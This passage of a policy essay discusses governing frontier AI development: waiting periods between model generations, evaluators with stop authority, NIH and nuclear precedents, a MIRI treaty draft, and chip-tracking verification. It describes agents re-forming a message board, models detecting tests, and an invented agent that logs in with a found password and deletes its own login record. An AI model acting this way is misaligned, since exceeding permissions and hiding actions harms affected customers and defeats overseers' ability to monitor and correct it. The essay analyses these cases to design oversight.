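The waiting period would delay development more. If Anthropic kept its 14-day wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, Lifland expects full automation of that research to come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. With the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends, the first would come about two months later and the second about three and a half to five months later. These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, and they come from a group that favours slowing down. Those for the longer wait also assume, generously, that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement.

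Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait per generation of Claude absurdly inadequate. He optimistically assumes six more generations after recursive self-improvement takes off, but even then the waits would total only 12 weeks. He had earlier compared Amodei's position to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and now thinks 85 km/h would have been more accurate than 50.

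The Straits Times attributes the gap between the 14 days and the 60 to 90 days to the pressure on AI companies to satisfy investors and keep up with competitors. That is probably right, and it is an argument for legislation, because a company that is the only one to wait 90 days falls behind, while a law would make its American competitors wait too.

### Seeing and stopping

Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, but Dario Amodei concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Brittney Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026). He therefore wants embedded evaluators to check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices.

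Access alone does not let an evaluator stop anything. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and intervene in time to change the outcome. Those people must also answer for failing to act. At present, they argue, companies build AI and make the decisions, and evaluators can examine it and give warnings, but nobody outside a company can stop the company.

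Amodei cites bank supervision as a precedent, but Rosenbacke and colleagues think his plan leaves out the features that make bank supervision work. A bank does not choose whether to pay its supervisor, and the supervisor can move from questions and warnings to binding orders.

One proposal for AI would pay evaluators from a pooled fund run by an independent body. A concern would go to a named senior manager, then to the company's board, then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. Someone who does not report to the chief executive would have the authority to stop a short, published list of actions: starting a training run above a stated size, releasing a model above a stated capability level, and letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox.

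The July attack suggests why the authority to stop a test matters. OpenAI's staff let the test continue after the June security alert. An embedded evaluator might have disagreed and written a report, but a supervisor with the authority to stop agents from operating outside a sandbox could have ended the test about two weeks before the break-in, if the supervisor had understood what the agents were doing.

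Supervisors do not always use their powers. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that the Swiss regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and had broad powers over it, but did not use the strongest of them before the bank collapsed in 2023. They therefore want AI companies to test their stop procedure under independent observation, or to admit publicly that they have never used it.

They would also have every company publish how long each generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. A review can reasonably take longer than training, so a longer review is only a warning sign. They are concerned about "review debt", in which a company starts on the next model before anyone has resolved the problems found in the last one. Each company would say in advance which checks it must finish before taking the next step.

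Rosenbacke and colleagues ask companies only to publish this information for now. A contract could give an outsider the power to stop work, and legislation would come later. They point out that American bank supervision also began by agreement, when the New York clearing house examined its own members. However, a company can refuse to renew a contract. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog observes that METR's access at Anthropic is voluntary, so the company could narrow it as soon as an audit threatened to delay training. Bank examiners have a legal right of entry, and AI evaluators will need one too if their findings are to have consequences a company dislikes.

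### Permission by experiment

Biologists have already worked under a system that required permission for particular experiments. In 1973 researchers learned to splice genes from other organisms into bacteria, a technique known as recombinant DNA. The following year Paul Berg and ten other scientists asked colleagues around the world to postpone experiments that might give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and experiments that gave them genes from animal viruses, some of which cause cancer. Other work could continue. Researchers met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to discuss how to resume the postponed experiments, and in June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines.

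The NIH prohibited a few kinds of experiment and assigned the rest to four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory bench to a sealed facility. For riskier work, researchers also had to use weakened bacteria that were very unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. Committees at universities checked compliance, and the NIH could withdraw funding from anyone who broke the rules. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months, until a panel of residents recommended letting them proceed with extra safeguards.

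The NIH could also correct its rules, and it relaxed them from 1979 as evidence of lower risk accumulated. In one experiment, government scientists put the DNA of a mouse cancer virus into bacteria and found the result far less infectious than the virus itself.

An AI authority could copy the NIH's graded permissions. It might leave small training runs alone, require a committee inside the company to approve the use of new models in AI research, and decide itself whether a model may change its successor's training code without human review. Like the NIH, it could move an activity to a lower category once researchers had shown it was safe.

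The NIH had a much easier job, however. Its rules bound scientists who depended on federal grants, and companies followed them voluntarily. Frontier AI developers do not need grants, so a government would have to require a licence or control their access to chips. The commercial stakes in AI are also far larger, and competition caused trouble even among the biologists. In 1977 a San Francisco team racing to clone the rat insulin gene used a DNA carrier the NIH had not yet certified, and later destroyed the clones.

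Containment is the more important difference. A weakened bacterium does not try to escape the laboratory, whereas OpenAI's agents had a new message board within days of losing the old one. Biologists could also test the hazard on a few mice in a sealed room. Tests on a small AI model may reveal nothing about the dangers of a large one, and the large model may detect that it is being tested.

### Whether a slowdown is workable

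Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, complains that pacing has become popular although "no one knows what that means". In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) still expects governments to attempt it, and fears that they will adopt a flawed version if nobody has prepared a better one. The AI Futures Project's options partly address this complaint by specifying what auditors would count, but they are much vaguer about the law.

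Lifland and colleagues think the US government could make companies slow down today with little preparation. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog replies that no statute mentions limits on compute or training, and that the Defense Production Act exists to increase factory output rather than to restrict data centres. This commenter expects a new law and the rules under it to take four to six years. Another points out that Congress has passed emergency laws within days. Blog comments are weak evidence for either timeline, but without a new statute, any order to stop training would probably face an immediate court challenge.

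Another objection is that slowing down now would be premature. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wants the government to identify first which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* proposes encouraging companies that cross a threshold to move resources to new applications, to serving customers or to making the research safer. This resembles the compute ration, but would apply only after a company crossed the threshold. Lifland and colleagues reply that by the time everyone agrees a milestone has been reached, AI may have passed more dangerous ones. They disagree among themselves about whether to slow down aggressively now, but all of them favour trials, such as requiring companies to use 5 to 20% of their compute for published safety work.

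Others doubt that companies would ever cooperate. In June the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown because Elon Musk would never take part (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). In September Musk responded to Amodei's essay by writing "Dario is right", but this didn't commit him to anything. Giansiracusa's objection is strong against voluntary restraint but much weaker against a law, which would bind Musk's company whether or not he agreed.

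The most serious objection to US restrictions is that American law does not bind China. Lifland and colleagues put the US lead at four to eight months. They think China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn a lot from American models and algorithms. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy or steal. If American companies also improved their security, the United States might have a larger lead when the most dangerous systems arrived. The government could lift the restrictions if China seemed about to overtake the United States.

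Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the usual estimates of the US lead over China miss the main American advantage, about nine times as much AI compute. As AI takes over more of the research, extra chips increasingly do the work of extra researchers, so a country with far more chips can slow down for a while and still move faster later. The argument would be weaker if export controls failed, or if China pooled its chips while American companies kept theirs separate.

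These replies make a short slowdown look feasible, but they do not show that it would be enough. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks "very small", and his November essay says little about needing other countries to join. Lifland thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slower development, far more than the American lead allows. He and his colleagues estimate that the United States can gain at most a year or so by acting alone, while an agreement with China could gain years or even decades. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate such an agreement.

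## International institutions and the problem of checking compliance

A country that slows its own AI companies gains time only until a foreign company catches up. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused, the most advanced Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, they expect developers elsewhere would catch up within a couple of years. An AI system that escapes human control in one country also threatens all the others. Lasting restraint therefore needs an agreement among governments, each of which will want proof that the others are complying.

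### Owning the danger or inspecting it

Governments faced the same problem with nuclear energy in 1946. The US State Department asked a committee under Dean Acheson how the world could use nuclear energy without an arms race. A panel of advisers led by David Lilienthal, which included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, wrote most of the resulting Acheson-Lilienthal report. It concluded that a ban on nuclear weapons would fail if it relied on inspection alone. A plant that enriches uranium looks much the same whether its owner wants electricity or bombs, so inspectors would have to guess at intentions. The advisers also doubted that good scientists would want to spend their careers policing others, and thought that inspectors who did no research of their own would fall behind the people they were watching.

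The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and run every plant capable of making material for a bomb. Countries could still do safer work, such as medical research, under licence. This monopoly would make violations much easier to recognise, because any national uranium mine would break the rules, whatever its purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so a government that seized those on its territory would gain little and alert the others.

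Bernard Baruch presented an American version of the plan to the United Nations that June and added punishments that no country could veto. The Soviet Union refused to give up its veto and wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first, and the plan failed.

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* recommends considering a monopoly again, this time for AI, because it would require less invasive monitoring, though countries might lose some sovereignty. If one international laboratory had the sole right to train frontier models, officials who found a large training run elsewhere would not need to determine its purpose. They would still have to find it, and the laboratory itself could lose control of a model. The same paper finds no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

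The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, follows the approach that Acheson's advisers rejected, in which countries own their reactors and the agency inspects them. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and inspectors count it, take samples and install cameras. If the inspectors' findings do not match the declaration, the agency's board of 35 countries can report the discrepancy to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. Iraq, North Korea and Libya all evaded the agency for a time, as Koonin notes, but few countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the treaty.

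*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a similar agency to harmonise and monitor national rules on AI. The comparison has a serious gap, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and exempts them from the full inspections that other members accept. Those five include the United States and China, the two countries an AI agreement would have to bind first. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues more broadly that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The START treaties are a better precedent for inspection between rivals. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that, under those treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive monitoring of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

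### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

The most detailed proposal for such an agreement on AI comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley where Scher, Abecassis and Barnett work. MIRI expects superintelligence built with current methods to lead to catastrophe, most likely human extinction.

Scher and colleagues argue that prohibition is justified even if extinction is unlikely, because a 10% chance, which they say many experts accept, is far above the risk that governments tolerate in industries such as nuclear power. They add that nobody, including regulators, knows how to align a superintelligence with human values, so a licensing agency could not reliably tell which projects were safe. They would therefore stop development until researchers had spent years successfully solving alignment problems and agreed that their methods worked, which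 could take decades.

The 10% estimate for an extremely bad outcome is an opinion, not a measured failure rate. In one survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of AI researchers put the chance at 10% or higher, so most put it lower. But someone who put it at 2% could still favour a halt, depending on what would be lost by halting.

According to MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026, the current draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of an existing model above 10^23. Anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 would have to submit the code, the data and an estimate of the compute, and both American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve it on site. Smaller runs would need no permission. These limits are low enough that nobody could lawfully repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. People could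 still use the existing model.

Owners of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to move them into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. Running at 40% of their peak speed, they would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and five years to reach 10^24, so an owner with too few chips to be covered by the rule could not easily break the main limit alone. Several such owners might break it by linking their chips over the internet, and the draft restricts research into that technique.

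The proposal by Scher and colleagues also restricts research into better AI chips and much more efficient training methods, because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but without this restriction the authority would have to monitor ever smaller clusters, and eventually home computers.

An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern by unanimous consent. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, monitor training and update the limits. In an emergency, its director-general could change the limits for up to 30 days without the Council's approval. Requiring unanimity would address the Soviet objection to Baruch's plan, since neither power could outvote the other. However, the Council would have to approve short-notice "challenge inspections" of suspicious sites, so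 a member could apparently block an inspection of its own facilities. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives countries no right to refuse such inspections, though no country has ever requested one.

Because the Council might deadlock, the draft lets individual governments act on their own. They could use their own spies. If they had credible evidence that somebody was trying to build superintelligence, they could impose sanctions or, as a last resort, carry out cyberattacks or military strikes on the facilities. The Council would review whether the force was necessary and proportionate. A country would have to give 12 months' notice before leaving, and during that time the others could make sure it did not keep the means to build a superintelligence.

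MIRI does not expect governments to accept all this at once. It suggests that they first jointly promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then set up secure communication between officials and give advance notice of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text from If Anyone Builds It, calls its numerical thresholds guesses and suggests leaving such details to later agreements, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did.

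Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist, that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections might leak secrets and that governments could abuse the monitoring. They also admit that the agreement might not last long enough.

Governments also may not have long to agree on a treaty that only limits training. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but only a few to run it. Barnett argues that once a dangerous model exists, inspectors must watch far more computers, and nobody can prove to a rival that every copy is gone. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could do enough AI research to produce a catastrophic successor, and AI already does a growing share of the research at Anthropic.

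### Restraint by threat and by self-interest

The 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on deterrence instead of a treaty. It was written by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that if one country makes a bid for AI dominance, its rivals will fear that it will succeed or that it will lose control of the AI, and will therefore sabotage the project. The rivals might begin with covert interference in training, go on to open cyberattacks on data centres or power stations, and finally bomb the data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the situation of the leading AI powers. To make deterrence more stable, they want governments to state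 clearly what would provoke an attack and data centres to be built away from cities. Separately, they want to keep chips and model weights away from terrorists.

Deterrence requires no trust and no inspectors, so it could operate if negotiations failed. But a government still has to know that a rival's project exists and how close it is to success before it can decide to attack, and a mistake could start a war between nuclear powers. Sabotage also does little about copied weights or a training method that the staff remember.

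| | Acheson-Lilienthal plan | IAEA | MIRI's draft | *Superintelligence Strategy* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Members** | All countries, through the UN | Most countries, with five nuclear powers exempt from full inspection | United States and China first, then others | None; each country acts for itself |
| **Voting** | Mostly left open; Baruch barred vetoes on punishment | Board of 35, usually by majority; vetoes in the Security Council | Unanimity on the Executive Council | None |
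| **Inspection** | An authority runs the dangerous plants and looks for illegal ones | Inspectors check countries' declarations | Monitored chips, supervised training and challenge inspections | Espionage |
| **Enforcement** | Early warning, so that others can respond | Report to the Security Council | Sanctions, then force as a last resort | Sabotage, up to military strikes |

In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, published on the national security site Just Security, the law professors Craig Martin and Michael Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Their second article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, proposes constraints on the development and deployment of frontier AI that countries could verify and report on, and that independent auditors could check. Their model is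 closer to MIRI's than to deterrence because it depends on checking what developers do.

Whether restraint is rational depends on how dangerous each government thinks the race is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country gains 10 by getting ahead and loses 10 by falling behind, and that everyone loses 100 in a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is 12% if one country races and 15% if both do. The table gives the first country's expected result.

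| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0 | −22 |
| **Race** | −2 | −15 |

A government does better to do what its rival does, whether that is holding back or racing. If it is unsure of its rival, it should hold back only if it puts the chance of secret cheating below about 22%, so good inspection could determine whether there is an agreement or a race. If the risks were 20% and 25%, it could accept up to a two-thirds chance of cheating. If they were only 5% and 7%, it would do better to race whatever the rival did, and an agreement would need penalties as well as inspectors.

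People disagree about whether a treaty is feasible partly because they disagree about how dangerous AI is. The greater they think the danger is, the weaker the verification they can accept, and those who think it is slight will find even excellent verification inadequate.

### Koonin's empty site

Koonin thinks AI inspectors would have nothing to inspect. Nuclear programmes need enrichment plants and reactors that satellites can see, and uranium that officials can track. Biological weapons leave fewer traces, though DNA screening can catch some attempts. He considers AI the hardest of the three to detect, because its chips are on sale, its methods are published, and its models are files that people can copy in seconds. He says nobody could tell from outside whether rented computers were training a 70-billion-parameter model or running a weather forecast. He concludes that people could develop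 AI in a bedroom or a bunker.

Some AI research needs so little hardware that it could be done in a bedroom. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that the computing power of fewer than eight H100 chips would have been enough to develop about half of the new methods in two well-known models. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. However, researchers need more chips to learn whether an idea still works in a large model, and many ideas do not.

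A frontier training run needs a data centre, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how large one has to be before outsiders can find it. Koopmanschap and Barten work for the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on existential risks, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulty. The best clue is cooling equipment that looks too large for the building. A facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs equipment of this kind. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every facility in its sample above about 10 megawatts and missed all four below that.

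The last two columns of the table below show how long each facility would take to reach MIRI's limit and the threshold in California's law if its chips ran at 40% of peak speed.

| H100s | What an outsider could see | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Fits in a 12-metre container, with ordinary air conditioning | 9½ months | 79 years |
| 1,000 | Coolers like those on a hospital or hotel | 4 weeks | 8 years |
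| 10,000 | Cooling plant far too large for the building | 3 days | 9½ months |
| 100,000 | A very large site that would be difficult to hide | 7 hours | 4 weeks |

Koonin's objection is therefore much stronger against a strict limit than a loose one. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips, which satellites would probably miss, could exceed MIRI's limit of 10^24 in a month but would need eight years to reach 10^26. Officials could enforce the higher limit more easily, though it would permit far more capable models. MIRI set its limit low to leave a margin for error, so a secret run just above it would not necessarily produce anything dangerous.

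These sizes are for facilities that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a concealed facility of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Those chips probably have many different owners, but a government that gathered a tenth of them could train a frontier model.

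### Checks that inspectors could use soon

New chips are the easiest part of compliance to check. TSMC makes almost all advanced chips, and only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the fast memory they require. Inspectors at these factories could record every chip and track it to a monitored data centre. If that failed, governments could halt production. A halt would be costly but hard to evade, because nobody can currently build such a factory in secret.

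In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe ten checks that the United States could introduce within about a year to enforce its export controls, and suggest that a future AI agreement could use them too. They rate on-site inspection as effective but expensive. Another check would measure how quickly a chip answers a message from a trusted computer nearby. Signals travel about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in one millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds must be within about 200 kilometres of that computer. An inspector could also demand at short notice that the owner send back a randomly chosen chip.

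Inspectors can still be fooled. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server company Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the group set up dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers in place of the machines it had already shipped. Prosecutors also allege that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the machines work.

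People are another source of evidence that needs no new technology. Scher lists whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work among the best ways to find a secret project. Few people can advance frontier AI, probably tens of thousands, so someone might notice if a government recruited many of them for a hidden laboratory. He suggests paying informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does with 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and offering asylum to their families. These methods will become less useful as AI systems do more of the research, because a secret project will then need fewer people who could inform on it or whose absence colleagues might notice.

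### Checks that still need development

Once inspectors have located a data centre, they need to find out what its chips are doing without exposing the owner's secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the research organisation RAND, describes three technical ways to do this. Security features inside each chip could keep a record of its work. Devices attached to the cables could intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with what the owner had declared. Or sensors could measure power use while a separate trusted computer repeated parts of the declared work, to check whether the results and the total amount of computing matched the declaration.

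Baker and colleagues think each of these three technical methods could eventually verify compliance almost independently of the others, as could whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence, so a state would have to defeat all six to cheat. But they expect determined states to get around the technical methods until engineers have made substantial progress. For instance, a country might worry that a rival's chips contained a hidden back door.

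Until those tools work, inspectors can stay in the data centre, read the logs and, if they remain unsure, switch the chips off and make sure nobody turns them back on. This approach is crude but reliable. However, a shutdown prevents the owner from using the chips for ordinary customers as well as for training, which makes any agreement harder to accept.

An agreement might need some methods of verification that do not exist yet. Nobody can verify that a developer has deleted a model, and Scher regards secret data centres as the hardest problem in verifying limits on research. Koonin is right about both problems, but he goes too far when he says that there is no facility to inspect, because the largest training runs still need enormous facilities.

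### Whether China would let inspectors in

Critics say that treaty plans rest on a misreading of Chinese politics. Scher and colleagues assume that world leaders who understood the danger would find the will to act. But the Chinese Communist Party also sees AI as a source of growth and military strength, and it sees US export controls as an attempt to hold China back. A plan to track every advanced chip could look like another such attempt. Foreign inspectors in military data centres, or rewards for Chinese scientists who inform on the state, would threaten the Party's control over its own institutions. Baker and colleagues note that Beijing had already retreated from stricter AI safety proposals amid discussion that "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security".

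This criticism is most serious for the methods that are otherwise most ready to use. Whistleblowing works poorly where informants expect to be imprisoned, and interviews reveal little if the interviewee's government has approved the answers. The criticism is less serious for chip tracking, much of which could be done at factories outside China.

Chinese refusal may not be permanent. The Soviet Union rejected intrusive inspection as espionage for decades, then accepted it in a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles. That change took a new leader and an economic crisis, and governments may not have that long to agree on AI. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Chinese and Western scientists supported an international body that could eventually set verification standards, perhaps with market access as the reward for compliance. The scientists do not speak for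 their governments, but their statement is evidence that some people in China would consider such a body.

The United States might refuse as well, because an agreement that let American inspectors into Chinese data centres would also let Chinese inspectors into OpenAI's, and possibly the Pentagon's.

### Tests that could settle the argument

Much of the dispute over verification is about engineering questions that governments could test before they negotiate. One agency could hide clusters of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 chips while another, with no inside knowledge, tried to find them. If the searchers regularly missed the 10,000-chip clusters, Koonin would be right that a treaty could not constrain a determined government. If they regularly found the 1,000-chip clusters, a limit near MIRI's would look much more enforceable.

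A second trial could test monitoring devices in a working data centre, with experts paid to disguise a training run as ordinary service to customers. Baker and colleagues recommend such pilot programmes and adversarial tests. Investigators could also keep tracing the missing chips, since the number still missing limits the size of any secret cluster.

The results would become outdated as algorithms improved, so governments would have to repeat the trials, each time comparing the smallest cluster they could find with the smallest one that could build something dangerous. The United States could run the first trials alone. A later round with China would also show whether the Chinese government was willing to let foreign inspectors into a building.

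## How the two tasks could fit in one regime

Even under an international agreement, national agencies would do most of the daily work. Lawmakers could give use regulation and development control to one agency, divide them between two, or spread them across several with narrower jobs. The choice matters because the same model can cause a trivial accident at a customer's office and a serious problem inside the company that made it, and the officials who hear about the accident may have no role in overseeing training.

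### The Atomic Energy Commission

In 1954 the US Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission three jobs. It had to go on making nuclear weapons, encourage companies to build nuclear power plants, and protect the public from those plants. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999*, an official history (Walker 2000), calls these jobs "in many respects inseparable and incompatible".

The conflict became public in 1956. A group of utilities led by Detroit Edison wanted to build a fast breeder, a more complicated reactor than the usual type, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The commission's outside safety advisers said they had too little information to be sure it could run there without endangering the public. But the chairman, Lewis Strauss, had already told Congress he would attend the groundbreaking on 8 August. On 2 August the commissioners voted three to one for a "conditional"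 construction permit, which put off the safety questions until the company applied to operate the reactor. Harold Vance, who voted for it, admitted the commission would not ordinarily issue such a permit, but said waiting "might delay a very important program". The commission refused to show the advisers' report to the governor of Michigan.

Congressional staff then considered splitting the commission and advised against it, mainly because they thought an agency that only regulated would struggle to recruit qualified people. Congress did split it in 1974, partly because critics distrusted an agency that promoted what it regulated, and partly because President Nixon wanted faster licensing during an energy crisis. According to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), the two successors opened on 19 January 1975. One took over energy research and the other, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission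 (NRC), safety.

The NRC (2014), which has an interest in saying so, credits the separation with making oversight of the industry credible. Walker claims only that the wish to build reactors was less likely to override the new agency's judgement on safety, and he calls his findings on this period preliminary. An independent regulator could still miss risks. In 1979 about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, after a small mechanical fault that regulators had not thought much about.

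Congress separated promotion from safety but left the safety work with one agency, the NRC, which went on issuing both construction permits and operating licences (roughly, permission to build and permission to use). This history is sometimes taken as a case for splitting up regulators, but it doesn't count against one agency doing both AI tasks, only against putting that agency in a department whose job is to help the industry grow. All three bills that Hashim and colleagues describe would put the AI regulator in the Commerce Department, which exists largely to promote American business.

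### One agency, two or several

A single agency would need only one technical staff, which is an advantage when AI companies are hiring the same people. Its investigators could also ask a colleague about an odd finding instead of filing a referral. But ordinary complaints would probably crowd out the rest of the work. Hiring software has thousands of identifiable victims who can write to their representatives, while a risky training run may have none until it is too late to prevent the harm. Other agencies already handle much of use regulation, and it would make little sense to take diagnostic software away from the Food and Drug Administration.

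The Great American AI Act, the draft that led to the FRONTIER Act, came close to splitting the two tasks between levels of government. According to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, it would have put frontier development under federal rules and largely left deployment and consumer uses to the states. Each level could then concentrate on its own task, but a state investigator who found something alarming would need to know whom to tell in Washington. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general opt in to receiving certain reports from the federal government, but addressing the risk of loss of control also requires a way for states to send information to the federal government.

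Separate bodies can also block each other. In the 1980s New York State refused to take part in emergency planning for the Shoreham reactor on Long Island. The NRC had granted a low-power licence, but the owner eventually agreed not to operate the plant in return for state concessions. An AI law would therefore have to specify what happens if one agency will not cooperate with another.

Ian Bremmer, who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI company Inflection, proposed at least three bodies in 2023. Bremmer and Suleyman (2023), in *The AI Power Paradox*, divided the work as follows:

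- A scientific panel, modelled on the UN's climate panel, would establish what AI can do and what risks it poses.
- An arms-control arrangement between the United States and China would monitor chips and data centres. Eurasia Group's *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023) adds the two countries' largest technology companies as members.
- A Geotechnology Stability Board, modelled on the body that watches for global financial crises, would respond to emergencies. It could take down a dangerous model that somebody had put online, or tell national authorities to do so.

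The plan comes fairly close to the division between the two tasks, since the second body would control development and the third would mostly act after something had gone wrong. Developers would have to prove their systems safe above some reasonable threshold. In *Building Blocks for AI Governance* (2023), Bremmer and Suleyman also argue that policymakers should match different tools to different risks, which is a reason to have more than one body. Their most questionable idea is making AI companies parties to international agreements. They think rules will fail without the companies that understand the technology. Governments would keep a final veto, but companies that help write the rules can weaken them long before any vote.

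The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts a regime complex for AI, meaning a set of overlapping institutions, none of which has authority over the others. Climate policy already works this way, with separate bodies for science, treaties and funding. For AI, the paper names four functions: building scientific understanding, setting standards, sharing the benefits, and protecting collective security. It gives three reasons for using several institutions: they can work on different problems at once, each can have the members that suit its problem, and some can start without waiting for a treaty.

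An informal club can become powerful. In 1989 the G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force to fight money laundering. It rates countries' laws, banks do less business with the countries it blacklists, and the UN Security Council has accepted its standards. The Carnegie Endowment suggests rating countries' AI rules in a similar way. It also warns that a regime complex can leave gaps, duplicate work, and let governments choose whichever institution suits them.

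Those faults are tolerable in research or standard-setting, where a second opinion is often useful. They are much worse when someone has to decide within days whether a training run may continue. The best arrangement is probably to leave existing regulators in charge of how AI is used and create a single authority to control its development, with no duty to promote AI. The regulators and the new authority could share a technical laboratory, since AI has the same shortage of qualified staff that worried Congress in the 1950s. They would also need a legal duty to pass information to each other.

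### From spoiled fish to a training run

Suppose a food wholesaler uses an AI agent to arrange deliveries. A trucking company's booking site lets each customer change an order once a day. To make a second change, the agent finds a trucking employee's password in an old email, logs in as that employee and moves the booking. It then deletes the record of the login from its own activity log. Another customer's delivery arrives a day late, and $30,000 worth of fish spoils.

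The table shows how a joint regime might handle this invented case. The deadlines are also invented, except the first, which is taken from New York's 72-hour limit for developers.

| Step | Information passed on | Deadline | Who decides | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Report** | The wholesaler sends its logs and the model's version to the use regulator and the developer | 72 hours after discovery | The use regulator decides whether to investigate | A court can narrow demands for documents |
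| **2. Investigation** | The trucking company's records reveal the deleted login | 30 days | The use regulator can bar the agent from outside accounts | A tribunal, within 14 days; the order stays in force |
| **3. Referral** | The use regulator sends its technical findings to the development authority, without customers' names or prices | 24 hours after finding anything on a published list of warning signs | The lead investigator, who must refer if the list applies | None, because a referral restricts nobody |
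| **4. Decision on training** | Evaluators inside the developer send test results and a list of projects that use the model | 5 days after referral | A three-member panel of the development authority | A court hearing within 7 days; any pause stays in force unless the court lifts it |
| **5. Warning to other users** | The development authority tells the use regulator which other products have the fault | 24 hours after the panel's decision | The use regulator can order updates or a recall | The same tribunal |
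| **6. Restart** | The developer submits evidence of a fix | 14 days after submission | The same panel | The same court |

Insurers or a court handle compensation for the fish. The development authority is concerned with the deleted record, because a model that hides its actions from a wholesaler might also hide them from engineers while helping to train its successor.

The evaluators therefore recreate the situation 200 times with the released model and 200 times with its partly trained successor. If the released model deletes the record 6 times (3%) and the successor 40 times (20%), the panel pauses the part of the training in which the successor practises using software tools and lets the rest continue. If the successor deletes it only twice, the panel might let all the training continue and ask for logs that the model cannot edit.

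The law would also have to say what happens if the panel is slow. A pause could end after 30 days unless the panel renews it with written reasons, so that officials cannot keep a company paused by doing nothing. A developer could abuse this by withholding data until the time ran out, so days when the developer has not answered a request for data should not count toward the 30.

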